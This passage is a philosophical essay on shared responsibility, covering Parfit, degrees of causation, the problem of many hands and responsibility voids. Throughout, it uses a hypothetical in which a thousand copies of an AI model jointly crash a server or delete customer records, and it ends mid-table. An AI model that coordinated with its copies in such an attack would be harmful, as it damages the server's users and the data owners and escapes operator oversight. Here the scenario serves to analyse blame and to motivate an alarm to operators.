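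Parfit imagines that a thousand people have each poured a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in the desert, and the cart is full. If you add another pint, a pint overflows, and it is then true of all 1,001 people that their pint made no difference. Parfit distinguishes you from the others because they had good reason to think their water would help, while you could see that the cart was full. He concludes that someone who believes a helping group is already too large has no moral reason to join it.

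Parfit states this rule only for benefits. He has to, because the matching rule for harms would imply that X has no moral reason to hold fire if he knows that Y's bullet will kill the victim. Most people would agree that a surplus helper can excuse himself by pointing to the others and that a surplus killer can't, but the set-of-acts principle by itself doesn't explain the difference. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), the philosopher Ben Eggleston made the related argument that Parfit's treatment of the shooters commits him to the view that mere participation can matter morally, which is inconsistent with Parfit's reasons for rejecting shares.

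Parfit also argues that acting alongside many others doesn't make a person's act less wrong. He imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. Each torturer used to turn the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times, and no single turn made a noticeable difference. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks that each torturer acts just as wrongly as he used to.

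One explanation of why each of Parfit's torturers acts wrongly is that each still adds as much suffering in total as if he had tortured one person, spread thinly over a thousand people. Parfit believes this but prefers not to rely on it, because many people deny that an unnoticeable harm is a harm. He relies instead on what the torturers do together. Only this second explanation works when acts are redundant. If 1,000 copies of an AI model bring down a server that 600 could have brought down, no copy adds any damage, so we can condemn what each one did only by appealing to what they did together.

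### Parfit's change of mind and Jackson's reply

Parfit later gave up the principle. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) writes of the supposed second mistake that "the mistake was mine: we never need to appeal to these effects". The draft begins by distinguishing objective from subjective rightness, which offers one way to do without sets of acts. X rarely knows for certain that Y's shot will kill. If X thinks there is a 10% chance that Y will miss, X's shot adds 0.1 expected deaths, which is enough to make it wrong. This is close to Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, where most of an agent's blame can come from the possibility that it was acting alone.

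It doesn't work for a shooter who is sure of the other's aim, because his shot then adds no expected harm.

Frank Jackson accepts that consequence. In *Which Effects?* (1997), he argues that only the group act is wrong, because X and Y could have spared the victim together, but neither could have improved matters alone. On this view, consequentialists, who judge acts by their effects, have no reason to avoid what Parfit called the second mistake.

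Jackson's position is consistent, and it avoids Eggleston's charge because it gives no weight to mere participation. But it is hard to see what follows from calling the pair's act wrong if X and Y have never met. A pair of strangers can't deliberate, feel guilty or go to prison as a pair. Jackson's defender could say that each shooter still tried to kill someone and deserves blame for that. This seems right, but it makes each of them guilty of something like attempted murder and nobody guilty of murder.

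### Full responsibility for everyone

Michael Zimmerman's *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) rejects division without relying on any theory about the effects of acts. Zimmerman thinks it misleading to talk of people sharing responsibility, because this suggests a fixed pie that is cut into smaller slices as more people share it. He denies that one person's responsibility ever shrinks merely because others are responsible too.

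His view is easiest to accept in the case of the two assassins. An assassin who shoots a man dead while acting alone is fully responsible for the death. If a second fatal bullet strikes at the same instant, the first assassin's intention, knowledge, self-control and aim are unchanged, and his bullet does just what it would have done without the second. It is hard to say what could have lowered his responsibility.

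Zimmerman extends this to a victim so hardy that it takes two bullets to kill him. Any fatal shot depends on other conditions, such as the victim having no wall in front of him and no bulletproof vest. Here the first assassin's shot is fatal only if someone else also shoots the victim, and Zimmerman sees no reason why this condition should reduce the assassin's responsibility when the others don't.

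This step is less convincing. We normally treat a missing wall as background and a second bullet as a cause. If we keep that distinction, the first assassin killed the ordinary victim outright but only helped to kill the hardy one. Someone could therefore reject the view that responsibility is divided like a pie and still think that the first assassin is less responsible when both bullets are needed to kill the victim. The table shows the result for each assassin on four approaches.

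| Case | Degree of responsibility | Weak NESS index | Zimmerman | Full responsibility only if the shot was enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assassin, one bullet is enough | 1 | 1 | full | full |
| Two assassins, one bullet is enough | 1/2 | 1/2 | full | full |
| Two assassins, it takes two bullets | 1 | 1/2 | full | partial |

No two approaches agree on all three cases, and the degree of responsibility reverses the order in the last column.

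The best reason to side with Zimmerman is that dividing responsibility would let killers reduce their own by recruiting others. If a thousand assassins fire and one bullet is enough, both the degree and the share are 0.001 for each of them, including one who recruited the other 999. Zimmerman's view avoids this result. It also doesn't require compensating the same loss a thousand times, since responsibility for a harm is separate from how the compensation is divided.

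The drawback is that Zimmerman has to give up some distinctions that other people want. Chockler and Halpern began from the idea that a voter in an 11–0 election is less responsible for the result than a voter in a 6–5 election. On Zimmerman's view, the extra votes on the winning side can't reduce a voter's responsibility. This seems tolerable for murder but less so for elections, though the intuition about elections may be about influence rather than responsibility.

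### Is one act ever more of a cause than another?

In *More of a Cause?* (2020), Carolina Sartorio argues against the idea that causation comes in degrees. She starts with two plausible accounts of what makes one act more of a cause than another, then finds cases where they conflict. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, sets out Sartorio's argument in detail before rejecting it.

Suppose you shoot someone and your bullet kills him. Now suppose instead that a bird collides with your bullet, slowing it so that it can no longer kill by itself. The bird also dislodges a boulder that could not kill him by itself either. Together, the bullet and the boulder kill him. You seem to contribute less in the second case, and a natural explanation is that your shot came less close to being sufficient.

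Suppose you are one of many people who shoot a victim at once, and any one bullet would have killed him. You seem to contribute less to his death than if you had been the only shooter, and the natural explanation is that your shot was further from being necessary.

| Case | Was your bullet enough by itself? | Would he have lived without it? |
|---|---|---|
| You are the only shooter | Yes | Yes |
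| The bird slows your bullet | No | Yes |
| You are one of many shooters | Yes | No |

Sartorio asks whether you are more of a cause in the second case or the third. You are more of a cause in the third if we go by closeness to sufficiency, but in the second if we go by closeness to necessity. She writes that she is "at a loss about what to say", and concludes that degrees of causation are an illusion we should explain away.

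Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility depends on necessity, but they do not argue for that choice. It is 1 for the bullet that the bird slowed and 1/10 for one of ten simultaneous shooters.

Lawyers doubted that causation comes in degrees long before Sartorio did. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, quotes Wright's 1988 statement that causation "is not a matter of degree". Braham and van Hees's indices measure degrees of causation using Wright's NESS test as their unit, even though Wright, the test's chief advocate, thinks causation has no degrees.

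Kaiserman holds that causation is all or nothing, but that events can contribute to a single causing to different extents. On his account a cause is, strictly speaking, several events taken together, which jointly necessitate the effect and each make a difference to it. To call one event "a cause" is only to say that it belongs to such a collection. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) explain the idea with Alice and Bob, who together surround a tree. Neither surrounds it individually, so it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to the surrounding. Kaiserman goes on to argue that a defendant should pay only in proportion to how much the wrongdoing contributed to the harm.

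This works well when there is one causing, but with surplus acts there may be several. In the fallen trunk case, each of the three pairs of walkers counts as a separate cause of the rescue, and each walker belongs to two pairs. Even if a walker contributes half to each causing it belongs to, we still don't have one number for the rescue as a whole. To get one, we would have to count or average over the pairs, roughly as Braham and van Hees's indices already do.

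### Cutting out the middleman

Baron and colleagues think that Kaiserman concedes too much, and they argue against degrees of contribution as well. They accept that it is reasonable to hold some people more responsible than others for the same outcome, but deny that doing so requires degrees of causation.

In an example from Sartorio, three people each pour ten litres of toxic liquid towards a lake. All of X's liquid reaches it, all of Y's evaporates, and one drop of Z's gets through. X seems more to blame for the pollution than Z. We can say that X caused more pollution than Z without saying that X was more of a cause of it. Causation can then be all or nothing, because what varies is the amount of pollution.

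In one example, a company director's actions lose a million dollars, another director's lose a hundred thousand, and the company goes bankrupt. We can compare the amounts lost without appealing to degrees of causation. If we think the second director is more liable because he was far more negligent, we can appeal to degrees of negligence, which are not degrees of causation either.

Deaths are harder to divide, since nobody can cause a percentage of one. For these cases, Baron and colleagues appeal to the features that other philosophers use to define degrees of causation. In their example, three pupils bully a fourth. X would do it regardless, Y joins in only if X goads him, and Z joins in if either of the others does. X's behaviour was the most necessary for the bullying and Z's the least. Someone who believes in degrees of causation would say that this makes X more of a cause, and therefore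 more culpable. Baron and colleagues say that X is more culpable because his behaviour was more necessary, without claiming that he was more of a cause.

One argument is that we can always explain differences in responsibility without appealing to degrees of causation. If someone claims that x was more of a cause of the outcome than y, the reason will be some fact about necessity, probability, transferred energy or the like, and we can connect that fact to responsibility directly. This has been called "cutting out the middleman".

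One objection is that the same argument would eliminate almost anything. If causation is counterfactual dependence, we could stop talking about causation and talk only about dependence, but few people think we should. Baron and colleagues accept this, and say that their argument so far shows only that we *can* do without degrees of causation. To show that we should, they use their own paper as an example. One author had the guiding idea and did almost no work, another put in most of the hours on tasks that anybody could have done, such as the bibliography, and another wrote most of the words. The co-authors may owe the most gratitude to the one who had the idea and still think that she should do the revisions. Each of these facts matters for some purpose, and choosing one as *the* degree of causation suggests that it matters most for every purpose.

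Kaiserman would reply that there are several measures, none better than the others except for particular uses. Baron and colleagues ask why they should all count as measures of causation. If causation is understood as necessity, closeness to sufficiency seems to measure something else, and accepting a separate kind of causation for every measure would be excessive.

I think the disagreement with Kaiserman is mostly about the word "causation".

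 Everyone in it agrees on which graded facts obtain and that they bear on responsibility.

### Combining the rankings

Someone who believes in degrees could still hope to combine all the relevant features into one overall verdict, much as we call a person healthy based on many separate tests. Baron and colleagues argue that this can't work either, using a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 and treating the features as the voters.

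Suppose three authors rank as follows. On ideas, A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C. On hours, the order is B, C, A. On words, it is C, A, B. If we go by the majority of features, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so nobody comes first. Arrow proved that this is not just a flaw in majority voting. With at least three things to rank, no method of combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

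- It gives a complete and consistent overall ranking, whatever the separate rankings are.
- If x is ahead of y on every feature, x is ahead overall.
- Whether x is ahead of y overall depends only on how x and y compare, and not on some third thing.
- No single feature always settles the overall ranking.

Baron and colleagues think that an overall degree of causation would have to meet all four, so there is no such thing.

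The argument from Arrow's theorem seems to prove less than its proponents claim, because the theorem assumes that we know only how causes rank on each feature. If the features also come with comparable numbers, a weighted average ranks the causes consistently and meets the theorem's other conditions. We would still have to justify the weights. Nobody has a principled way to weigh necessity against sufficiency, which is a serious problem but doesn't prove that a consistent ranking is impossible.

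The argument may also rule out more than they want. They say that degrees of causation must yield a single ranking because punishment depends on who is most responsible overall. But responsibility also depends on several things, including negligence, effort and the amount of harm. If the theorem rules out an overall ranking of causes, it seems to rule out an overall ranking of the culpable too. They answer that there are many kinds of responsibility, such as moral and legal, which we don't usually combine. That doesn't help within a single kind, where a judge who has to pass sentence still needs a ranking.

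### The case for degrees

Demirtas defends degrees of causation against four objections. Some philosophers object that most theories treat causation as on or off. He replies that a belief is either justified or not, but some beliefs are better justified than others. He adds that the main theories leave room for degrees. If causes transfer energy to their effects, some transfer more than others. If causes raise the probability of their effects, some raise it more, as a heavy rainstorm raises the chance of a car accident more than slightly outdated glasses do.

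Others say that when an outcome needs every contribution, none can be more of a cause than the rest. Demirtas imagines a tank that needs ten gallons of water. Suzy supplies seven and Timmy supplies three. Both contributions are necessary, but Suzy seems to have contributed more.

Demirtas replies to Sartorio that philosophical theories conflict all the time. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which acts are right, and hardly anyone concludes that rightness is an illusion. This is a fair reply to an argument that moves straight from conflict to illusion. But a utilitarian and a Kantian each think the other is wrong, while Sartorio finds both of her criteria plausible and has no idea which to follow. Her position is more like that of someone asked whether a long thin field is bigger than a short wide one, without the concept of area. The right reply would be to supply the equivalent of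 area, and Demirtas says explicitly that he isn't defending any particular measure.

The remaining objection is that degrees of causation seem to have implausible moral implications. In one example, ten teenagers push a boulder off a trapped climber, and it takes all ten. They all try as hard as they can, but one is slightly stronger than the others. If she is more of a cause of the rescue, she seems to deserve more praise, which is hard to believe. Demirtas answers that this follows only if praise is proportionate to causal contribution, and that we can reject that assumption rather than degrees of causation. His defence of degrees therefore does not automatically support using a causal measure as a measure of blame.

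His positive argument is that too much of what we say depends on degrees of causation for us to reject them. Historians ask whether nationalism was more of a cause of the First World War than militarism, and courts ask which of two factories contributed more to polluting a river. He admits that each question might have another explanation, but says that degrees of causation would explain them all. Baron and colleagues would deny that the questions have a single explanation, since one may concern necessity and another the amount of harm.

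They have the better argument here when the outcome has parts. In another of Demirtas's examples, Suzy picks 600 apples and Billy picks 400 to fill an order for 1,000. It is enough to say that Suzy picked more of the apples. Demirtas concedes in a footnote that it is hard to see how talk of portions applies when several people kill someone.

Psychological experiments offer some support for degrees of causation, since people give intermediate answers when asked how far one thing caused another, though they may be reporting how confident they are. Goh (2020), in *Strevens's Counterexample to Lewis's "Causation as Influence", and Degrees of Causation*, appeals to intuition more directly. Sylvie and Bruno fire identical lead balls at a jar, and the balls collide and swap paths, so that Sylvie's ball breaks the jar. Goh thinks it is clear that Sylvie's shot is a cause, and equally clear that it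 is at least as much a cause as Bruno's. A sceptic about degrees can accept this, because if causation is all or nothing, any two causes of an outcome are equally causes of it. Only a clear judgement that one shot was more of a cause than the other would count against the sceptic.

### What remains for identical copies

Even if Baron and colleagues are right, the facts the measures are based on still hold. In a threshold case, we can report how many others would have had to hold back before an act became decisive, and how many sufficient sets the act belongs to, without calling these numbers degrees of causation or responsibility.

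This is often enough for AI copies. If each of a thousand copies deletes some customer records, an investigator can divide the harm by counting the records each copy deleted. Copies of the same model may also play different roles. If one copy posted the instruction that set off the other 999, it resembles the leader of the bullies, and its act was more necessary than theirs.

The server is different, because it is either up or down. Suppose again that 1,000 copies send their requests at the same moment and 600 are enough to take it down. Stopping 400 copies would still leave enough, so preventing the outage would have meant stopping at least 401. That is useful for an engineer to know, and it doesn't depend on any view about degrees of causation. But such facts are the same for every copy. The copies also don't differ in negligence, effort or planning, which Baron and colleagues use to distinguish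 between people who jointly cause a death.

The thousand copies tie on every feature, so any sensible method will rank them equally and Arrow's theorem causes no difficulty here. But an equal ranking is compatible with each copy bearing all the responsibility, a thousandth of it, or none.

If only 600 copies had attacked, the harm would have required every one of them. With 1,000, no particular copy was necessary, but each was just as close to being sufficient, since it still supplied one of the 600 requests that were enough. This is a milder version of Sartorio's conflict, and we can't tell from these facts whether the extra 400 copies made each of the others less responsible. Zimmerman would say that they didn't, because nothing about any of the first 600 has changed. Parfit's 1984 principle also implies that each copy acted wrongly in both attacks, as one of a set that together did the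 harm, provided that a copy is the kind of thing that can act wrongly.

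## The problem of many hands and decisions for which no member is responsible

Organisations can do harm for which no particular member seems answerable. For example, many officials contribute in different ways to the policies of a modern state, which makes it hard to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in his 1980 paper *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He thought that the usual responses, which rely on hierarchical or collective responsibility, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and chosen.

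Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that a political leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that doing so often ends the search for anyone else responsible. Blaming only the organisation treats its members as all equally guilty or all innocent. It is easier to hold individuals responsible if we describe the outcome narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused all the damage from an oil spill, but somebody may have caused the failure to take the usual precautions at the well. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because a competent executive should expect common kinds of mistake even without foreseeing the particular one.

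Thompson accepts that the harm can still exceed what we can fairly blame on individuals. He would therefore appoint named overseers after a disaster to answer for the organisation's structure from then on. He criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks for declining to judge individuals. Among other things, it blamed a "failure of imagination", but a reformer can't tell from that which office to redesign.

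The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Teams write most software, and she observed that each member can disclaim responsibility for the result. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine involved in deaths and injuries at six sites. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits her four barriers to accountability: many hands, the excuse that software always has bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and the ownership of software without liability for it.

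Responsibility is hard to assign in such cases partly because nobody knows who did what. With AI copies, that information may be available. But even if a log records every request from every copy, an investigator can know exactly what each one did and still not know which of them to hold responsible.

### A decision that every member opposed

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2007 for the stronger claim that a group can be responsible for a decision even when none of its members is. He called this the "problem of no hands". Later writers call such a decision a responsibility void.

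*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees 2009) examines in detail an example in which three co-workers decide whether to give up some pay to buy a safety device. Their rules require them to vote on three premises rather than directly on that question, and they buy the device if and only if a majority accepts each premise.

| Member | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Is the pay cut bearable? | Own view of the purchase |
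|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 0–3 |

A thinks the pay cut is too large, B thinks the device won't work, and C thinks there is no real danger. Each therefore has a good reason to oppose the purchase. But A and B outvote C on the danger, A and C outvote B on the device, and B and C outvote A on the pay cut. All three premises pass, so the workers buy the device and take the pay cut. Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma.

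Pettit says that if the spouses of the poorer workers complain, each member can truthfully reply that he or she opposed the purchase and could not have foreseen where the procedure would lead. The spouses can therefore blame only the group. He thinks they must be able to blame it, because otherwise people could organise themselves so that nobody ever had to answer for what they did together.

Each premise got exactly the two votes it needed, so all six yes votes were decisive and the outcome was not overdetermined. If A had denied the danger, that premise would have failed and the workers would have kept their pay. Each member has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure and a share of 1/3 on the weak NESS index. Pettit's members have an excuse that doesn't depend on causation, because they voted honestly and nobody wanted the result.

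### Avoiding a contribution

Braham and van Hees reply that Pettit has left out a fact we need to judge the case. On their account, an agent is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if three conditions hold:

- Agency: the agent chose autonomously, which requires at least the ability to plan and to act for reasons.
- Causal contribution: the agent's act was a cause of the outcome under the NESS test.
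- Avoidance: the agent had a reasonable alternative that gave it a better chance of not contributing.

They make the avoidance condition precise by defining the avoidance potential of an act. This is the number of combinations of acts the other agents might rationally choose in which the agent's own act would not be a cause of the outcome. An agent fails to avoid contributing if some reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential.

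This condition is about whether an agent could have avoided contributing to the outcome, which is different from whether he could have prevented it. Suppose two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, and sniper 2 would have fired no matter what sniper 1 did. Sniper 1 could not have saved the victim, but he could have held his fire, and then he would not have been a cause of the death. Braham and van Hees therefore hold him responsible, along with sniper 2.

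In Pettit's committee, A could have voted no on all three premises. The device would then have passed only if B and C had both voted yes on everything, and in that case their votes would have been enough without A's. So A could have made sure not to contribute, and so could B and C. All three are responsible if it was reasonable to expect them to vote against their beliefs. If it wasn't, none of them had a better alternative, and Pettit is right that no member is responsible.

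Braham and van Hees think that whether people should vote for what they believe depends on the kind of question. A committee of experts should perhaps report what its members believe, but a voter who drops a hopeless favourite for a candidate with a chance does nothing wrong. They also mention Frank Hindriks's suggestion that it is always reasonable to expect people to vote for what is true. On that view, a member who is wrong about the device can be responsible for the mistake. In their later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation*, they side more firmly with tactical voting and treat Pettit's void as the product of a moral rule against it.

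It still seems a lot to ask A to deny a danger that A believes is real. It may be better to look for responsibility before the vote. Braham and van Hees note that the verdict depends on which choices we include. Someone who votes against a decision may still be responsible for it if the vote would not have happened had she refused to join the committee. By the same reasoning, Pettit's workers might be responsible for accepting rules that could impose a purchase they all opposed, although Pettit would say they couldn't have known.

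The reply also has a drawback, as one of Braham and van Hees's own examples shows. Joan would like to go to a wedding with two friends. One is going to a concert whatever happens, and the other will go to the wedding only if all three do. Joan goes to the cinema with the second friend. Braham and van Hees say she is responsible for missing the wedding but not for the three friends' failure to be there together, since they were never all going to be there.

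Their definition seems to give the opposite answer. Joan's trip to the cinema was enough to ensure that not all three were at the wedding, so it was a cause of that outcome. Like sniper 1, she had a reasonable alternative that avoided contributing, since she could have gone to the wedding alone. To blame the sniper and excuse Joan, we need something besides the avoidance condition, and the obvious candidate is that shooting people is wrong.

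Overgrazing raises the same issue. Braham and van Hees consider herders who together ruin a shared pasture because each does best by grazing as many cattle as possible, whatever the others do. They hold responsible any herder who could reasonably have avoided contributing by keeping fewer cattle. The same would apply to Friedenberg and Halpern's hundred fishermen, whose individual blame was close to zero because each was right to think that the fish would die anyway. Grazing cattle is not wrong in itself, however, and Braham and van Hees compare it to a Sunday drive in a large car, which some philosophers think leaves the driver with no responsibility for climate change. Under Braham and van Hees's definition, the driver is responsible if the drive was a NESS cause and staying at home was reasonable.

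### Voids or fragmentation

If voids are bad, we might try to design procedures that never produce them. Braham and van Hees prove that this has a price. They consider three properties that a procedure might have:

- Non-dictatorship: no single agent can force every possible outcome.
- Completeness: whatever happens, at least one agent is responsible for each feature of the outcome.
- Uniformity: all the agents who are responsible for some feature of the outcome are responsible for exactly the same features.

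"Voids or Fragmentation", by Braham and van Hees, proves that a decision procedure must be dictatorial if it has both completeness (no voids, so some member is responsible for every outcome) and uniformity (no fragmentation, in which members are responsible for different features of the same outcome). A group without a dictator can therefore rule out voids only if responsibility is sometimes fragmented.

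For example, a university department must hire Ben, Alice or Charlie. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote ends in a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in Ben's favour. Someone who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, because she helped to create the tie and could have made that outcome less likely by voting for Charlie. She is not responsible for the hiring of a man, because voting for Alice was the best way to avoid it. Someone who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not for the hiring of a theorist. The chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

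This seems fair enough for a department, where the chair had more power. Braham and van Hees are more worried by the American presidential election of 2000. George W. Bush won Florida and New Hampshire, although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together had more votes than he did in each state. Nader's supporters could have made a Bush victory less likely by voting for Gore, so they are responsible for his victory, although most of them were politically far from Bush. If they had switched, they would have been responsible for Nader's defeat. Gore's voters are not responsible for Bush's victory, since they had already done what they could to prevent it.

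Braham and van Hees recommend accepting fragmentation rather than voids. They admit that fragmentation makes people's responsibility harder to compare, because we would have to weigh one feature of an outcome against another. The theorem shows only that any such procedure produces a void or fragmentation in some possible case, which may never occur. It also assumes at least three possible outcomes. If a server can only be up or down, there is only one feature to be responsible for, so responsibility for an outage can't fragment.

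They also show that responsibility voids can arise without a committee. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether at a station or a café, and they guess differently. Neither could have made a missed meeting less likely by choosing the other place, so neither is responsible for it.

### When a procedure rules out voids

In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) ask which committee procedures never produce a decision for which no member is responsible, if members may vote however they like. In the procedures they study, each member answers yes or no to several questions. The group's answer to each question is yes if enough members say yes, and a fixed rule turns the group's answers into a decision.

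They assume that members know the procedure but have no idea how the others will vote. One ballot is better than another for avoiding a decision if it avoids the decision whenever the other ballot would, and sometimes when the other wouldn't. A member is responsible for a decision if the group makes it and the member could have cast a better ballot for avoiding it. If no better ballot exists, the member has done everything possible to avoid the decision and is not responsible.

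In Pettit's case, a member does as much as possible to avoid the purchase only by voting no on every premise. The purchase can go through only if at least two members vote yes on something, so someone is always responsible for it. If all three members vote yes on every premise, none of them could have changed the result alone, but all three are responsible because each could have done more to avoid the purchase by voting no each time.

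Other procedures do allow voids. Suppose three experts advise a government on a farm policy. They vote on whether it would increase inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether the country needs a surplus. The government adopts the policy if it wouldn't increase inequality and the last two answers match. All three say that it wouldn't increase inequality and would produce a surplus, but that the country doesn't need one. The committee rejects the policy, and this turns out to be a mistake.

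No other ballot would have been a better way for an expert to avoid rejection. Denying the surplus, for example, would have made her last two answers match. But if one of the others had said that there would be a surplus and a need for it, and the other had said that there would be no surplus but a need for one, her actual ballot would have led to adoption and the alternative to rejection. Every other alternative has the same problem. All three experts did as much as possible to avoid rejecting the policy, so none of them is responsible.

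It is strange that Duijf and Van De Putte hold nobody responsible for a rejection that all three experts' answers called for, but hold everybody responsible in Pettit's case for a decision that everyone opposed. They say that their definition gives no special weight to what members believe. The void also depends on assuming that the experts know nothing about how the others will vote. If each expert expects the other two to vote as she does, she could avoid contributing to the rejection by saying that there would be no surplus but a need for one. The other two votes would then be enough to reject, so by Braham and van Hees's test all three experts are responsible.

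Duijf and Van De Putte prove that a procedure is immune to voids for a given decision if and only if no ballot both supports the decision and does as much as possible to avoid it. If such a ballot existed and everyone cast it, the group would make the decision and nobody would be responsible for it.

A procedure is guaranteed to be immune if it meets a simpler condition. If changing the group's answer to a question from no to yes can bring a decision about in some cases, it can't undo that decision in others. Pettit's case meets this condition because a yes can only help the purchase. The farm case doesn't, because a surplus counts for the policy if the country needs one and against it otherwise.

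They also give a geometric version. The procedure is immune if and only if the sets of answers that don't lead to the decision contain a core with two properties. First, the core consists of every set that gives particular answers to certain questions, whatever its answers to the others. Second, any set outside the core that doesn't lead to the decision can be turned into one in the core by changing answers one at a time, in any order, without ever reaching the decision. In Pettit's case, the core is three noes, because turning a yes into a no never leads to the purchase. In the farm case, only two sets of answers lead to adoption, and they differ on both the surplus and the need. Changing either answer alone leads to rejection, so there is no core.

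Voids can also arise in ordinary hiring. Suppose a committee invites candidates who meet all three of its criteria, rejects those who meet none, and discusses the rest. Some member is always responsible for an invitation or a rejection. But a yes vote can move a candidate into the group to be discussed or out of it, so no ballot is better than any other for avoiding a discussion. By this definition, nobody is responsible when a candidate ends up in that group.

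### Responsibility for the gap

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent is responsible only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did.

Two factories store a pollutant beside a river, and it takes 15 kg to kill the fish. If factory A has 20 kg, factory B has 10 kg and both dump everything, only A is responsible, because the fish would have died even if B had dumped nothing. If each has 10 kg and both dump everything, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by dumping nothing.

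If A and B each have 20 kg of waste and decide at the same time whether to dump it, neither can guarantee that the fish will live. Jiang and Naumov call the set of cases where the harm occurs and nobody is responsible the responsibility gap. Here, it contains every case in which the fish die, including the one where A dumps its waste and B doesn't. In that case, A avoids responsibility only because B might have dumped too. This is hard to accept, because A killed the fish by itself and they would have lived if it hadn't dumped.

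Jiang and Naumov narrow the gap by having the factories decide in turn. If A holds back and B, knowing this, dumps its waste, B is responsible. Give-way signs work the same way, since they set which driver must decide first and so who is at fault in a crash. But if A dumps its waste, B can no longer save the fish, so a gap remains.

A could have avoided this gap, however, by holding back, because then either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for killing them. Jiang and Naumov call A second-order responsible, meaning that it is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. Their example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the programme chair assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible, and otherwise the chair is second-order responsible.

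With three factories of 20 kg each, deciding in the order A, B, C, it may be that nobody is second-order responsible either. If A dumps its waste, neither B nor C can save the fish or prevent the gap. A is then third-order responsible, because holding back would have guaranteed that somebody was responsible at a lower order. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each decide once, in turn, someone is always responsible at some order up to n. Checking whether the first d orders are enough is very hard in general. The problem is complete for the class Π₂d₊₁, whose questions have 2d + 1 alternating layers of "for every" and "there exists", so each extra order adds two more layers.

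They prefer second-order responsibility to blaming a group. Suppose factory A holds back its waste, and then factories B and C both dump theirs. The smallest group that could have saved the fish is B and C together, and each can blame the other. But only B is second-order responsible, so there is one factory to hold to account.

The drawback is that the last polluters may escape responsibility entirely. If both of the original factories dump 20 kg, A is second-order responsible and B is not responsible at any order, although it put just as much poison in the river. Once A has dumped its waste, B can do the same without becoming responsible.

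### Power or participation

Suppose again that 1,000 copies of an AI model are running and that 600 simultaneous requests will bring down a server. No copy can stop the others. Whether a copy is responsible depends on which abilities responsibility requires. The table assumes for now that copies can be responsible at all.

| Case | Could have guaranteed prevention | Could have prevented it, given what the others did | Could have avoided contributing |
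|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 act and 1,000 are needed | All 1,000 | All 1,000 | All 1,000 |
| Only 600 act and 600 are needed | None | The 600 that acted | The 600 that acted |
| All 1,000 act and 600 are needed | None | None | All 1,000 |

The middle column shows the results of the but-for test. Jiang and Naumov's definition is even stricter, because it holds no copy responsible when exactly 600 act. A copy that held back couldn't have been sure that 600 of the other 999 wouldn't attack. Their definition depends on how many copies could have acted, even if most of them never did.

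Higher-order responsibility doesn't help if the copies decide at the same time, because no copy can then guarantee that the gap is avoided either. If the copies decide in turn, each knowing the earlier choices, and their requests all arrive together, the first-order gap contains the cases where the first 999 copies include at least 600 attackers, the second-order gap those where the first 998 do, and so on. The 400th-order gap contains only the cases where the first 600 copies all attack. Any of them could have avoided that gap by holding back, so when all 1,000 attack, each of the first 600 is responsible at order 401. Oddly, the last 400 are not responsible at any order. The order is always the surplus plus one, and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by that number.

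If responsibility requires power, an operator can remove responsibility by adding one surplus copy to the attack, as with the side-effect penalties. This kind of loophole worried Pettit, and it is a strong reason not to use power as a test for blame. Power is more useful before the event, when an engineer wants to know which copies could still stop an attack.

The avoidable-contribution test closes this loophole, because a copy that didn't send a request would not have contributed. But the test only determines whether a copy bears some responsibility. Braham and van Hees deliberately don't specify how much, so the test is compatible with a degree of 1/401, a share of 1/1,000 or the full responsibility that Zimmerman would assign.

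The test can also clear every copy if they were all honestly mistaken. Braham and van Hees describe responsibility voids in which each member has a justified but false belief about the situation. They think the conditions for this are rather peculiar in committees, but the conditions seem less peculiar for copies of one model. If one request is harmless and each copy is justifiably certain that no other copy is sending one, none could have been expected to hold back. A thousand copies with the same training and information could easily make the same justified mistake at once, which is unlikely for a thousand people.

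None of this applies if a copy lacks the agency that Braham and van Hees require. They assume that their agents have it, so we can't use their theory to determine whether an AI system does. If it doesn't, we would have to look for responsibility among the people who built, launched and supervised the copies, and the problem of many hands would arise again among them.

Those people can do something about it in advance, such as giving every copy a way to alert an operator who will always stop the attack in time. Each copy could then guarantee that the server stays up, and an outage would happen only if every copy stayed silent. If none of them raises the alarm, every copy that knew about the attack is responsible under all three tests, even if it sent no request. Such an alarm does for copies what Thompson wanted overseers to do for government departments, and it works however many surplus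 copies there are.

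## What each measure gives a thousand redundant AI copies

Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI model send requests to a server at the same moment, and no copy raises the alarm. As before, q is the number of requests needed to take the server down. The table gives one copy's number under each measure, for four values of q.

| Measure | q = 1 | q = 501 | q = 991 | q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
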